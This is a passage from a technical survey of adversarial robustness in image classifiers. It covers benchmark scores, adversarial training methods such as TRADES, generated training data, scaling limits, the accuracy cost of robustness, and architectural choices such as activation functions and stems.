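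The first version of this re-evaluation also had an error. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the perturbation budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so some perturbations were as much as ten times larger than the budget. Fort found the bug, and the figures above are corrected. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program, because an attack score is an upper bound on robustness only if the attack stayed within the threat model.

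They write that attacks have eventually broken every defence of this general kind, except those based on training with adversarial images. RobustBench's rule against random outputs would have kept Ensemble Everything Everywhere off the leaderboard, but no entry rule can guarantee that AutoAttack is strong enough to test the classifiers that remain.

### Reading the leading scores

In Bunzel's 2026 comparison, the models with the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both use MeanSparse, a technique that suppresses small variations inside an already robust network. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) reports that the technique raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28% at ℓ∞ 8/255, and on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12% at ℓ∞ 4/255. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench more recent than 2024, so these records were about two years old.

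The CIFAR-10 model from the earlier examples, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, misclassifies 6.4% of the test images, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 18.3%, or about one in five of those it had classified correctly. The ImageNet model, a MeanSparse version of the Swin-L network, misclassifies 21.2% of images without an attack. An attacker with only half the budget used on CIFAR-10 can make it misclassify another 16.7%, which is also about one in five of those it had classified correctly.

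Both robust accuracies are upper bounds from AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks would also be useful on these models because of how MeanSparse works. When a value inside the network is close to its average, MeanSparse replaces it with the average, so small changes to that value have no effect and its gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues add the operation after training because the zero gradients are an obstacle to training. Values further from the average pass through unchanged, so the network still has gradients overall, and the zeros don't show that its robustness is false. But an attacker could leave the operation out, craft perturbations on the remaining network and try them on the full one, as Zhang and colleagues did with CrossMax. Bunzel's comparison uses only AutoAttack scores, so it would not show whether another attack has since lowered either record.

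Even an exact score would only count the fragile test answers, so a user could not tell from it whether the answer for her own image is fragile. Robust accuracy also varied greatly between classes in the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and colleagues examined, and was especially low for deer.

A user can attack her own image without knowing its true label by testing whether the classifier's answer changes, rather than whether it becomes wrong. AutoAttack takes up to 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 random trials on an image that withstands all four of its attacks. If any attack changes the answer, she knows the answer is fragile, though it may still be correct, like the 18.3% in the test. If all four fail, she has some evidence that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct.

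### Random instead of worst-case perturbations

Robust accuracy counts an answer as a failure if any allowed perturbation changes it, however unlikely that perturbation is to occur by chance. Wang, Webb and Rainforth argue that this can be the wrong standard when nobody is attacking. They imagine a network that diagnoses disease from medical images, where different hospitals' equipment adds random noise to the images. The network might withstand every perturbation on 80% of images, but ordinary noise might often fool it on the other 20%. They would prefer a network that gives the right answer under 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an attacker could fool it on many more images.

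*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines probabilistic robustness for an image x with true class y as the probability that the classifier still answers y after random noise is added to x. The noise comes from a stated distribution and keeps the image within a stated distance of x. The paper compares 13 training methods using 229 models, ten network architectures and seven datasets, and reports clean accuracy, robust accuracy under four attacks, and probabilistic robustness.

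The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, and its limit is on the same 0-to-1 scale as the attack budgets, so a limit of 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255. Adversarial training here means training on images that PGD has perturbed.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Survives noise up to 0.03 | Survives noise up to 0.12 |
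|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

AutoAttack makes the network with standard training misclassify every image it had classified correctly, while random noise of about the same size changes almost none of those answers. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar contrast with handwritten digits. Some images are more vulnerable to noise than the average suggests, however. For about 10% of the images this network classifies correctly, more than 1% of random perturbations up to 0.03 cause an error, compared with 2% of such images for the adversarially trained network.

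Adversarial training gives the best noise results in the table, although it is designed to withstand attacks. *PRBench* cautiously suggests that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve probabilistic robustness. But its noise figures count only images that the network classified correctly to begin with, on the grounds that an answer that is wrong and stays wrong isn't robust in any useful sense.

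The measure that Wang, Webb and Rainforth propose for a whole classifier counts every image, and this can reverse the ranking. The standard network classifies 94.85% of images correctly and withstands noise up to 0.03 on 97.64% of those, or 92.6% of all images. The adversarially trained network reaches only 83.5%, because it makes more mistakes even without noise. (Both figures leave out wrong answers that noise happens to correct.) With noise up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network leads again, at 79.5% against 44.6% for the standard network. A hospital with slightly noisy scanners and no attackers could therefore do better with the standard network, despite its 0% robust accuracy.

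Probabilistic robustness is also easier to estimate for a single image. A user can add random noise to her photograph 1,000 times and see how often the answer changes. If it never does, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such perturbations would change it. A failed attack gives her no comparable figure for the worst case. But her estimate applies only to the kind of noise she added, and independent noise on each pixel doesn't imitate blur or bad lighting.

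## Training methods that make boundaries more robust

Standard training adjusts a network until it labels its training images correctly, regardless of how close the decision boundary is to them. Adversarial training alters each training image to fool the network, then trains the network on the altered version, which pushes the boundary away from the original image. Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) that the competitive models on RobustBench all rely on adversarial training.

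### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Madry and colleagues gave the method its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), though others had already worked with versions of it. The aim is to find weights θ that solve

min_θ E[ max_δ L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where x is a training image, y its label, δ a perturbation within the budget, L the cross-entropy loss and E the average over training images. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as high as possible, and the trainer chooses θ to make that highest loss as low as possible.

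Each training step first attacks a batch of images, then updates the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) use typical settings for CIFAR-10. They attack each image in a batch of one or two thousand with ten steps of PGD, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The basic method then calculates the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

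The toy classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 gives the point (3, 1) a score of 8. The two-class version of softmax, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts this to a probability of 99.97% for the correct class, so the loss is only 0.0003. With a learning rate of 1 (which scales each change to the weights), one step of standard training on this point changes the weights by about 0.001 and hardly moves the boundary.

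An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5 can move the point to (1.5, −0.5), where the score is −2.5 and the loss is 2.58. One step of adversarial training at the same learning rate changes the weights from (3, 4) to about (4.39, 3.54) and b from −5 to −4.08. The original point's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary rises from 1.14 to 1.59, so the same attacker can no longer reach the boundary. A real network is harder to train because moving the boundary away from one image can bring it closer to another.

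The attacks also increase the computation needed for training. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten PGD steps, each training step takes nine times as much computation as usual. PGD also only approximates the maximum in the formula, so a network could learn to resist the perturbations used in training but not the worst ones within the budget. Madry and colleagues found that training on multi-step PGD attacks made networks resistant to them. Training on attacks made for other, similar networks did not protect against an attacker who knows the network.

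### TRADES: separating two kinds of error

A network can fail under attack because it was wrong about the image to begin with, or because the image is too close to the boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The ordinary error is the share of images the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The MeanSparse model that leads on CIFAR-10 has an ordinary error of 6.4% and a boundary error of 18.3%.

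Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, has a loss with one term for each kind of error:

L( f(x), y ) + (1/λ) · max L( f(x), f(x′) ),

where x′ can be any image within the budget around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second compares the network's output on the original image with its output on the perturbed one, and PGD again approximates the maximum. The weight 1/λ, which later papers call β, determines how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

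Suppose a network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for frog, and an attack changes them to 40%, 50% and 10%. The first term of the loss, which measures error on the original photograph, is 0.40. The second term is usually the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and here it is 0.16. The total loss is 0.56 if the second term has a weight of 1 and 1.36 if it has a weight of 6, so at the higher weight most of the loss comes from the change in the probabilities.

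Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different weights and a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. The last column of the table is the difference between the two accuracies.

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 34.15% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

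Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and increases robust accuracy by 18. Raising it from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2 points and increases robust accuracy by only 1, because most of the fall in boundary error comes from images that the network now gets wrong without any attack. On handwritten digits, raising the weight across the whole range lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier.

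On a larger network, TRADES with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy. Madry and colleagues' method had reached 87.30% clean accuracy and, under a similar attack, 47.04% robust accuracy.

The second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use the true label, so researchers can calculate it on unlabelled images. It falls when any answer becomes more stable, even a wrong one, so TRADES relies on the first term to make the answers correct. *THAT* (2021) criticises the second term because, when there are many classes, most of the penalty comes from classes with almost no probability, which people ignore in practice.

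### Margins and boundary thickness

TRADES and ordinary adversarial training use the same perturbation budget for every image. Some images are closer to another class, and a single budget can be too large for them and too small for the rest. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2018, works on each image's distance to the boundary. For an image the network classifies correctly, MMA searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error and lowers the loss at that point, which pushes the boundary away from the image. For an image the network gets wrong, it lowers the ordinary loss, because pushing the boundary away would only protect the wrong answer.

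A classifier's margin on a dataset is the smallest distance from any image in it to the boundary. Linear support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, maximise this margin exactly. For deep networks, nobody can compute it exactly in general. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) proposes another measure that is easier to calculate.

They start from a random training image x_r, which the network assigns to class i, and attack it until they have an image x_s in another class j. Along the straight line between the two images, g is the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The boundary thickness is

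Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ],

where x(t) moves along the line as t goes from 0 to 1, and the integral is the fraction of the line on which g is between α and β. Yang and colleagues usually set α to 0 and β to 0.75. If the line has length 1 and g is in that range for 30% of it, the pair of images contributes 0.3. Thickness is therefore the average distance over which the network goes from a tie to a clear preference. (This β has nothing to do with the one in TRADES.)

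Thickness depends on the network's confidence as well as on the position of the boundary. In the toy classifier, g reaches 0.75 when the score is about 1.95, so the thickness is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Doubling the weights and b halves the thickness without moving the boundary. Thickness and robustness are therefore different properties, and experiments are needed to determine whether thicker boundaries tend to be more robust in practice.

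Yang and colleagues first compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial images. Networks trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, had the thinnest boundaries. Those trained with weight decay had thicker ones, and those trained with mixup had the thickest. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image halfway between a cat and a truck is labeled half cat and half truck. The networks with thicker boundaries were also more accurate on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images.

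Yang and colleagues then varied the adversarial training of a ResNet-18 in five ways, such as changing the learning rate, strengthening weight decay or stopping early. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap between their results on training and test images. An estimate of the average margin did not separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones. The minimum margin was even less useful, because every network had some images almost on its boundary.

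"Noisy mixup" is designed to thicken the boundary by sometimes blending a training image with pure noise, which has a class of its own. Compared with ordinary mixup on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 78.5% to 83.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 96.0% to 94.4%. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 2.0% to 11.7%, still far below what adversarial training achieves. Thickness seems to be a useful sign of robustness among networks trained in similar ways, but this experiment gives little reason to thicken boundaries instead of training on attacks.

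### Robust overfitting and generated images

Stopping adversarial training early helps avoid what Rice and colleagues, in a 2020 paper, called robust overfitting. Standard training usually benefits from running longer, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images starts to fall after a certain point, even as it keeps rising on the training images.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, show how much adversarial training can overfit. They trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for 400 epochs, or passes through the data. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.37% at its best, after 91 epochs, but 45.29% by the end. By then, its robust accuracy was nearly 60 points higher on the training images than on the test images.

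Researchers still debate why adversarial training makes networks more robust on training images than on new ones, but many think the dataset is too small. Adversarial training requires the network to give the right label throughout a region around each training image. A network with enough capacity can fit its boundary to each of 50,000 such regions separately, without learning anything that keeps the boundary away from new images. More training images make it harder to fit each region separately and leave fewer gaps between the regions.

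Wang and colleagues generated more training images with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in a series of steps. Their model was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. For each class, they generated new examples, five million in all, scored them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the highest-scoring fifth. Each training batch contained 30% original images and 70% generated ones. For larger sets, they kept every generated image and reduced the share of originals to 20%. They counted 50,000 images as an epoch regardless of how many they had generated, so training took no longer than before.

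With 100,000 generated images, the same network's robust accuracy peaked at 58.85% and then fell to 53.42% by the end of training. With a million, it ended at 63.50%, with no overfitting. Fifty million raised it only to 64.51% because the network was too small to make use of them all. A larger network trained for longer on 50 million images reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy, compared with 66.11% and 88.74% for the best earlier model trained without outside data.

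The quality of the generated images also affects robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues measured quality with the FID score, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. A million images made in five steps, with an FID of 35.5, gave 57.78% robust accuracy, while a million made in 20 steps, with an FID of 1.8, gave 63.35%. Simpler ways of adding variety, such as cutting out part of an image or pasting in part of another, gave no further improvement.

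The diffusion model was trained only on the original 50,000 photographs. Its images help the classifier learn more from those photographs, but they add no new observations of cats or trucks. A rise in robust accuracy from generated images is therefore no evidence that the classifier will do better on photographs from another source.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more generated images would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For perfect generated images, the formula is

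L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where L is the loss on test images under attack, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. For imperfect generated images, B and E also depend on the FID score.

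The formulas suggested that the previous best model had been too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, had about one percentage point higher robust accuracy. A larger training run on 300 million different generated images then reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues later added MeanSparse to a network with these scores.

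Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated the formulas far beyond their experiments. They predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. This extrapolation is uncertain because a better training method could change the constants, but it suggests that scaling the present methods alone won't close the gap.

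To find out why accuracy under attack might have a limit, researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The people were right on about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the unaltered versions. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the model still classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

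Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer clearly shows its original class. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four raters (three people and GPT-4) named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had made the original object look like something else. Excluding the invalid images would raise the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

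The study tested only three people, all from the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that people misjudge some of them even without an attack. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks designed to fool them. The agreement with the predicted limit could be partly luck.

The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark. Researchers chose a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the assumption that it leaves the true class unchanged, but this seems to be false for about 7% of the test images when the attack targets a very robust network. On those images, a classifier gets credit for keeping the original label even though people no longer see that class. A model with 100% robust accuracy would therefore give some answers that its users would have good reason to reject.

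### Pretrained models

A more recent approach, by Huang and colleagues, uses a diffusion model's internal representations as well as its images. An internal representation is the list of numbers the model computes partway through removing noise from an image. Huang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's representation of the attacked image closer to the diffusion model's, after a small extra network has translated between the two. The diffusion model stays fixed during training, and the finished classifier runs without it.

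A diffusion model is trained to remove noise, so small perturbations should not easily disturb the features it learns. Huang and colleagues tested this by putting a linear classifier on top of a diffusion model's representation. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a network with standard training, but at larger perturbation budgets it was not robust enough to do without adversarial training. Adding their method to adversarial training improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

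For ImageNet, they started from versions of DINOv3, a large image model from 2025 that learned from unlabelled images, and continued with adversarial training, using perturbations of up to 4/255 and four million generated images. The pretraining supplies useful features before the compute-intensive attacks begin. The computation required is a greater obstacle for models that handle both images and language, because their ordinary training already takes so much. Bartoldson and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that making such models robust is practical.

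### The cost in accuracy

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust models, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the new model loses by being robust. Bunzel compared RobustBench's models with standard models of the same architecture, or of a related one when he couldn't find a published accuracy for an exact match.

| Benchmark | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to matched standard model | Mean gap, exact matches only |
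|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points (41 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points (30 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points (10 models) |

Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate. This makes little difference for CIFAR-10 and none for ImageNet, where every match is exact. The figure for CIFAR-100 is much less certain, because only ten of its 38 models have an exact match. The standard accuracies also come from various papers and model collections, so the networks in a pair may differ in more than their robustness. For example, many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on extra data. A standard network trained on the same data might be more accurate than the one in the comparison, in which case the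 true loss of accuracy is larger than the figures here.

The averages include old models, and newer ones are more accurate. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. But only two of the matched models had higher clean accuracy than their standard counterparts, and neither was ahead by more than 0.4 percentage points.

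A gap of 7.59 points means that the average robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 759 more of every 10,000 unaltered images than its standard counterpart. A user whose images nobody attacks is less likely to get a correct answer from the robust model.

### Whether the cost is inherent

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is inherent in robustness and not just a result of poor training. Zhang and colleagues give a simple example of such a trade-off, in which images are points on a line from 0 to 1 and the true class alternates in stretches of length ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly makes no ordinary errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is also 50%.

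The example depends on how we count errors. Moving a point by ε can change its true class, and the perfect classifier then changes its answer to match. If we scored each answer against the true class of the moved point, this classifier would make no errors. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. The invalid images in CIFAR-10 suggest that the definition matters for photographs too.

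This objection doesn't apply to the example given by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the true class stays the same. There, a classifier can reach the highest accuracy only by combining many weak clues, all of which a small perturbation can reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore these clues and so loses the information they carry. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the information in real photographs comes from clues like these.

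Other theoretical work points to causes that researchers can address. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes one study that traced vulnerability to classifiers too simple for their task, and another that suggested using unlabelled data to improve robustness without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues' experiments support the second idea, though they used generated images. Without these images, the best version of their network had 84.41% clean accuracy and 54.57% robust accuracy. Adding 20 million of them and training for longer raised these figures to 92.58% and 67.31%. Because both rose so much, the accuracy lost to robust training cannot all be inherent.

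Yet the trade-off persists even with plenty of data. With a million generated images, lowering the TRADES weight from 5 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 91.12% to 92.46% and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 62.32%. This trade-off is much smaller than the one Zhang and colleagues found in 2019, which suggests that a shortage of data caused much of the original loss of accuracy. People can still recognise most of the attacked images that fool the best networks, so those images must contain clues to their class even after the perturbation. No training method has yet taught a network to use these clues without losing some accuracy on ordinary images.

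## How architecture affects robustness

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and the calculation each layer does. To measure how much architecture contributes to robustness, researchers have to train different architectures in the same way. Leaderboards don't provide that comparison, because their entries also differ in size, training data and length of training.

Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) shows how much training can change robustness when the architecture stays the same. They trained ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 4/255, and a basic setup gave 37.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Starting from a network pretrained with standard training added 4.5 points, heavier data augmentation added 4.9, and training for 300 epochs instead of 50 added 2.1, bringing robust accuracy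 to 48.6%. For another network, ViT-S, robust accuracy ranges from 36.6% to 44.0% across their own results and those they collected from earlier papers. Enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels a side also raised the robust accuracy of a bigger ConvNeXt from 56.1% to 57.3% without retraining.

### Depth and width

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. In the common ResNet design, blocks of convolutional layers form several stages, and the grids shrink from one stage to the next. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is its number of channels.

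Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, gave many ImageNet networks the same fast form of adversarial training and kept their size at about 26 million weights. With a fixed number of weights, a deeper network has to be narrower. They described this balance with the ratio

1/(n − 1) · Σ Wᵢ/Dᵢ,

where Wᵢ and Dᵢ are the width and depth of stage i, n is the number of stages, and the sum leaves out the last stage. ResNet-50, a standard network, has a ratio of 32. The most robust networks in a random sample had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, so they were deeper and narrower. Ratios close to zero made training unstable. The redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in its first three stages, with widths of 36, 72 and 140, which gives a ratio of 9.

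The last stage has only one block. Earlier research found that shrinking this stage lowers a network's Lipschitz constant, a bound on how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. This explains why a small last stage might help, but the preferred ratio for the other stages comes mainly from experiments.

Peng and colleagues then added three more changes, one after another. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD at 4/255.

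| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + new first layers | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| + squeeze and excitation | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + smooth activation function | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Squeeze and excitation is a small added component that rescales each channel based on the contents of all the channels. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The gains in robust and clean accuracy are clearly larger than the variation between runs, except for the 0.15-point gain in clean accuracy from the new first layers. Together the changes improve both accuracies, whereas raising the weight in TRADES improves one at the expense of the other. Part of the accuracy loss in robust networks therefore comes from using an architecture poorly suited to adversarial training.

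The gains also overlap. When each change is made separately to the original ResNet-50, the gains in robust accuracy add up to more than 11 points, but together the changes raise it by 9. A component's contribution therefore depends on what else is in the network.

### Smooth activation functions

After most layers, a network applies an activation function to each number separately. The usual one in convolutional networks, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its slope jumps at zero, so it is 0 for an input of −0.01 and 1 for an input of 0.01. SiLU, which is x/(1 + e^(−x)), has a similar shape but no corner at zero, and its slopes at the same two points are 0.495 and 0.505.

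According to the usual explanation, which Amini and colleagues describe, the choice of activation function affects robustness because ReLU's corner at zero makes it harder to find strong adversarial images during training. The network then trains on weaker attacks than the perturbation budget allows. A smooth function gives the training attack more reliable gradients to follow.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) replaced ReLU in a ResNet-50 with GELU, a smooth function. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 26.41% to 35.51%, and clean accuracy from 66.77% to 67.38%. When Peng and colleagues made the same replacement, robust accuracy under PGD rose by only 2.5 points, or 3.5 with SiLU. Both studies found a benefit, but its size is uncertain because they used different attacks and training schedules. Smooth functions whose shapes the network learns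 during training did no better than plain SiLU.

### The first layers and downsampling

A network's first layers, called the stem, shrink the image before the main calculation. A patch stem cuts the image into separate squares and summarises each one. A convolutional stem shrinks the image more gradually, using overlapping filters.

Peng and colleagues tested ResNet-50 with 4-by-4 input patches at different amounts of overlap. Robust accuracy was 31.7% with no overlap, and rose to 32.4%, 32.8% and 33.2% when patches started three, two and one pixels apart. A convolutional stem that postpones some of the downsampling reaches about the same accuracy as the one-pixel spacing. Both gradual downsampling and overlap seem to help.

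Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of stem in three architectures, each trained from scratch in the same way. The convolutional stem raised robust accuracy by 0.5 points in ConvNeXt-T, 1.8 in a version of ConvNeXt that works on patches throughout, and 2.6 in ViT-S. The gain almost disappeared in larger ConvNeXts, which were trained for 50 epochs from pretrained networks.

The convolutional stem improved robustness much more against kinds of attack that the networks were not trained on. All the training attacks used an ℓ∞ budget. Against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 2, the stem raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy from 28.9% to 40.2%. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has this effect.

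Overlap and gradual shrinking help, possibly because they reduce aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid shrinks too crudely. Suppose a row of a channel is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the network keeps every second value. The result is 1, 1, 1, 1, or 0, 0, 0, 0 if it starts one place later, so a fine pattern becomes a uniform bright or dark area. An attacker could use this to turn a barely visible pattern of pixel changes into a large change deeper in the network.

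Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, found less aliasing in adversarially robust networks than in ordinary ones. She proposes frequency low-cut pooling, which uses a Fourier transform to split a channel into coarse and fine patterns, removes the patterns too fine for the smaller grid, and then shrinks the channel. With this method, the row in the example becomes 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 wherever the sampling starts.

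Grabinski reports that changing the pooling to reduce aliasing makes networks more robust even without adversarial training. It also stabilizes single-step adversarial training, which takes less compute than multi-step training. Single-step training can suddenly fail when a network learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones, and she found that aliasing rises when this happens. We can't tell from comparing robust and ordinary networks whether low aliasing causes robustness or results from it. The pooling results are better evidence because changing the pooling alters aliasing directly.

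### Whether the gains survive better training

Peng and colleagues' architectural changes improve robustness more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. With full adversarial training on ImageNet, the changes raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. On CIFAR-10, with a million generated training images, the gain was 3.45 points for a network of 37 million weights and 1.31 points for one of 267 million. With 50 million generated images, the larger network gained only 0.38 points, from 70.69% to 71.07%. This gain amounts to 38 of the 10,000 test images, and a second training run might not reproduce it.

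Better architecture and more data may partly solve the same problem on CIFAR-10, so a network with enough data would gain less from a better design. Architecture would still matter for ImageNet, where the gain was almost seven points even in a network with more than 100 million weights.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them, however far apart they are. When these networks became competitive around 2021, several papers reported that they were much more robust than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues objected that these papers had compared a convolutional network, ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights to a transformer with about 86 million, and had trained the two differently.

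"Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?" compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights and nearly the same clean accuracy. After standard training, DeiT-S had 22.1% robust accuracy against perturbations of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, and ResNet-50 had 17.8%. At 4/255, both had 0%. After adversarial training, DeiT-S reached 35.50% and ResNet-50 reached 26.41%. But DeiT-S uses the GELU activation function and ResNet-50 uses ReLU, and switching ResNet-50 to GELU raised it to 35.51%. DeiT-S's whole lead after adversarial training therefore came from its activation function rather than from attention.

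Even this comparison didn't use identical training, because neither network trained well with the other's recipe. ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. DeiT-S did train with the convolutional recipe, but its robust accuracy under 100-step PGD fell by 8.4 points. Using the same recipe for both networks can therefore favour the architecture it was designed for. A fairer comparison would give each network equal computation and an equally careful search for good settings, but this would require much more computing overall.

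Later studies included newer designs. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) presents ARES-Bench, a benchmark of 55 ImageNet models. Three of its adversarially trained networks have 83 or 84 million weights. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the convolutional ConvNeXt-B had 56.8% robust accuracy, and the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B had 57.3% and 49.7%. The two transformers were much further apart than Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, so whether a network is a transformer is a poor guide to its robustness. The largest Swin beat the largest ConvNeXt by 62.3% to 60.1%, but the test used only 1,000 images, so the difference was 22 images.

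Singh and colleagues also found ConvNeXt-B more robust than ViT-B, but by much less. With a convolutional stem in both models and 250 epochs of training, ConvNeXt-B had 56.1% robust accuracy and ViT-B had 54.7%. But ViT-B did better against ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training, with 56.3% to ConvNeXt-B's 49.1%. They conclude that neither architecture is clearly better.

Liu and colleagues suggest that modern networks of both kinds owe their robustness mostly to shared features, including patch inputs, larger filters and fewer activation functions. The controlled experiments contradict part of this. Overlapping stems did better than separate patches, and robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to 24.8% when Peng and colleagues cut the activation functions in each ResNet-50 block from three to one. Newer networks may be more robust for other reasons, or these features may help only in combination.

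### MeanSparse

Some methods add a component to a trained network. MeanSparse, which produced the record scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, modifies the inputs to each activation function. Amini and colleagues run the training images through the trained network and record the mean and standard deviation of every channel. MeanSparse then changes any value within a set number of standard deviations of its channel's mean to that mean, and leaves other values unchanged.

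For example, if a channel has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the multiple is 0.2, every value between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. Amini and colleagues reason that values near the mean are so common that small differences among them carry little information about the class. Replacing these values with the mean therefore discards little useful information, and it removes many small changes that an attacker could have combined.

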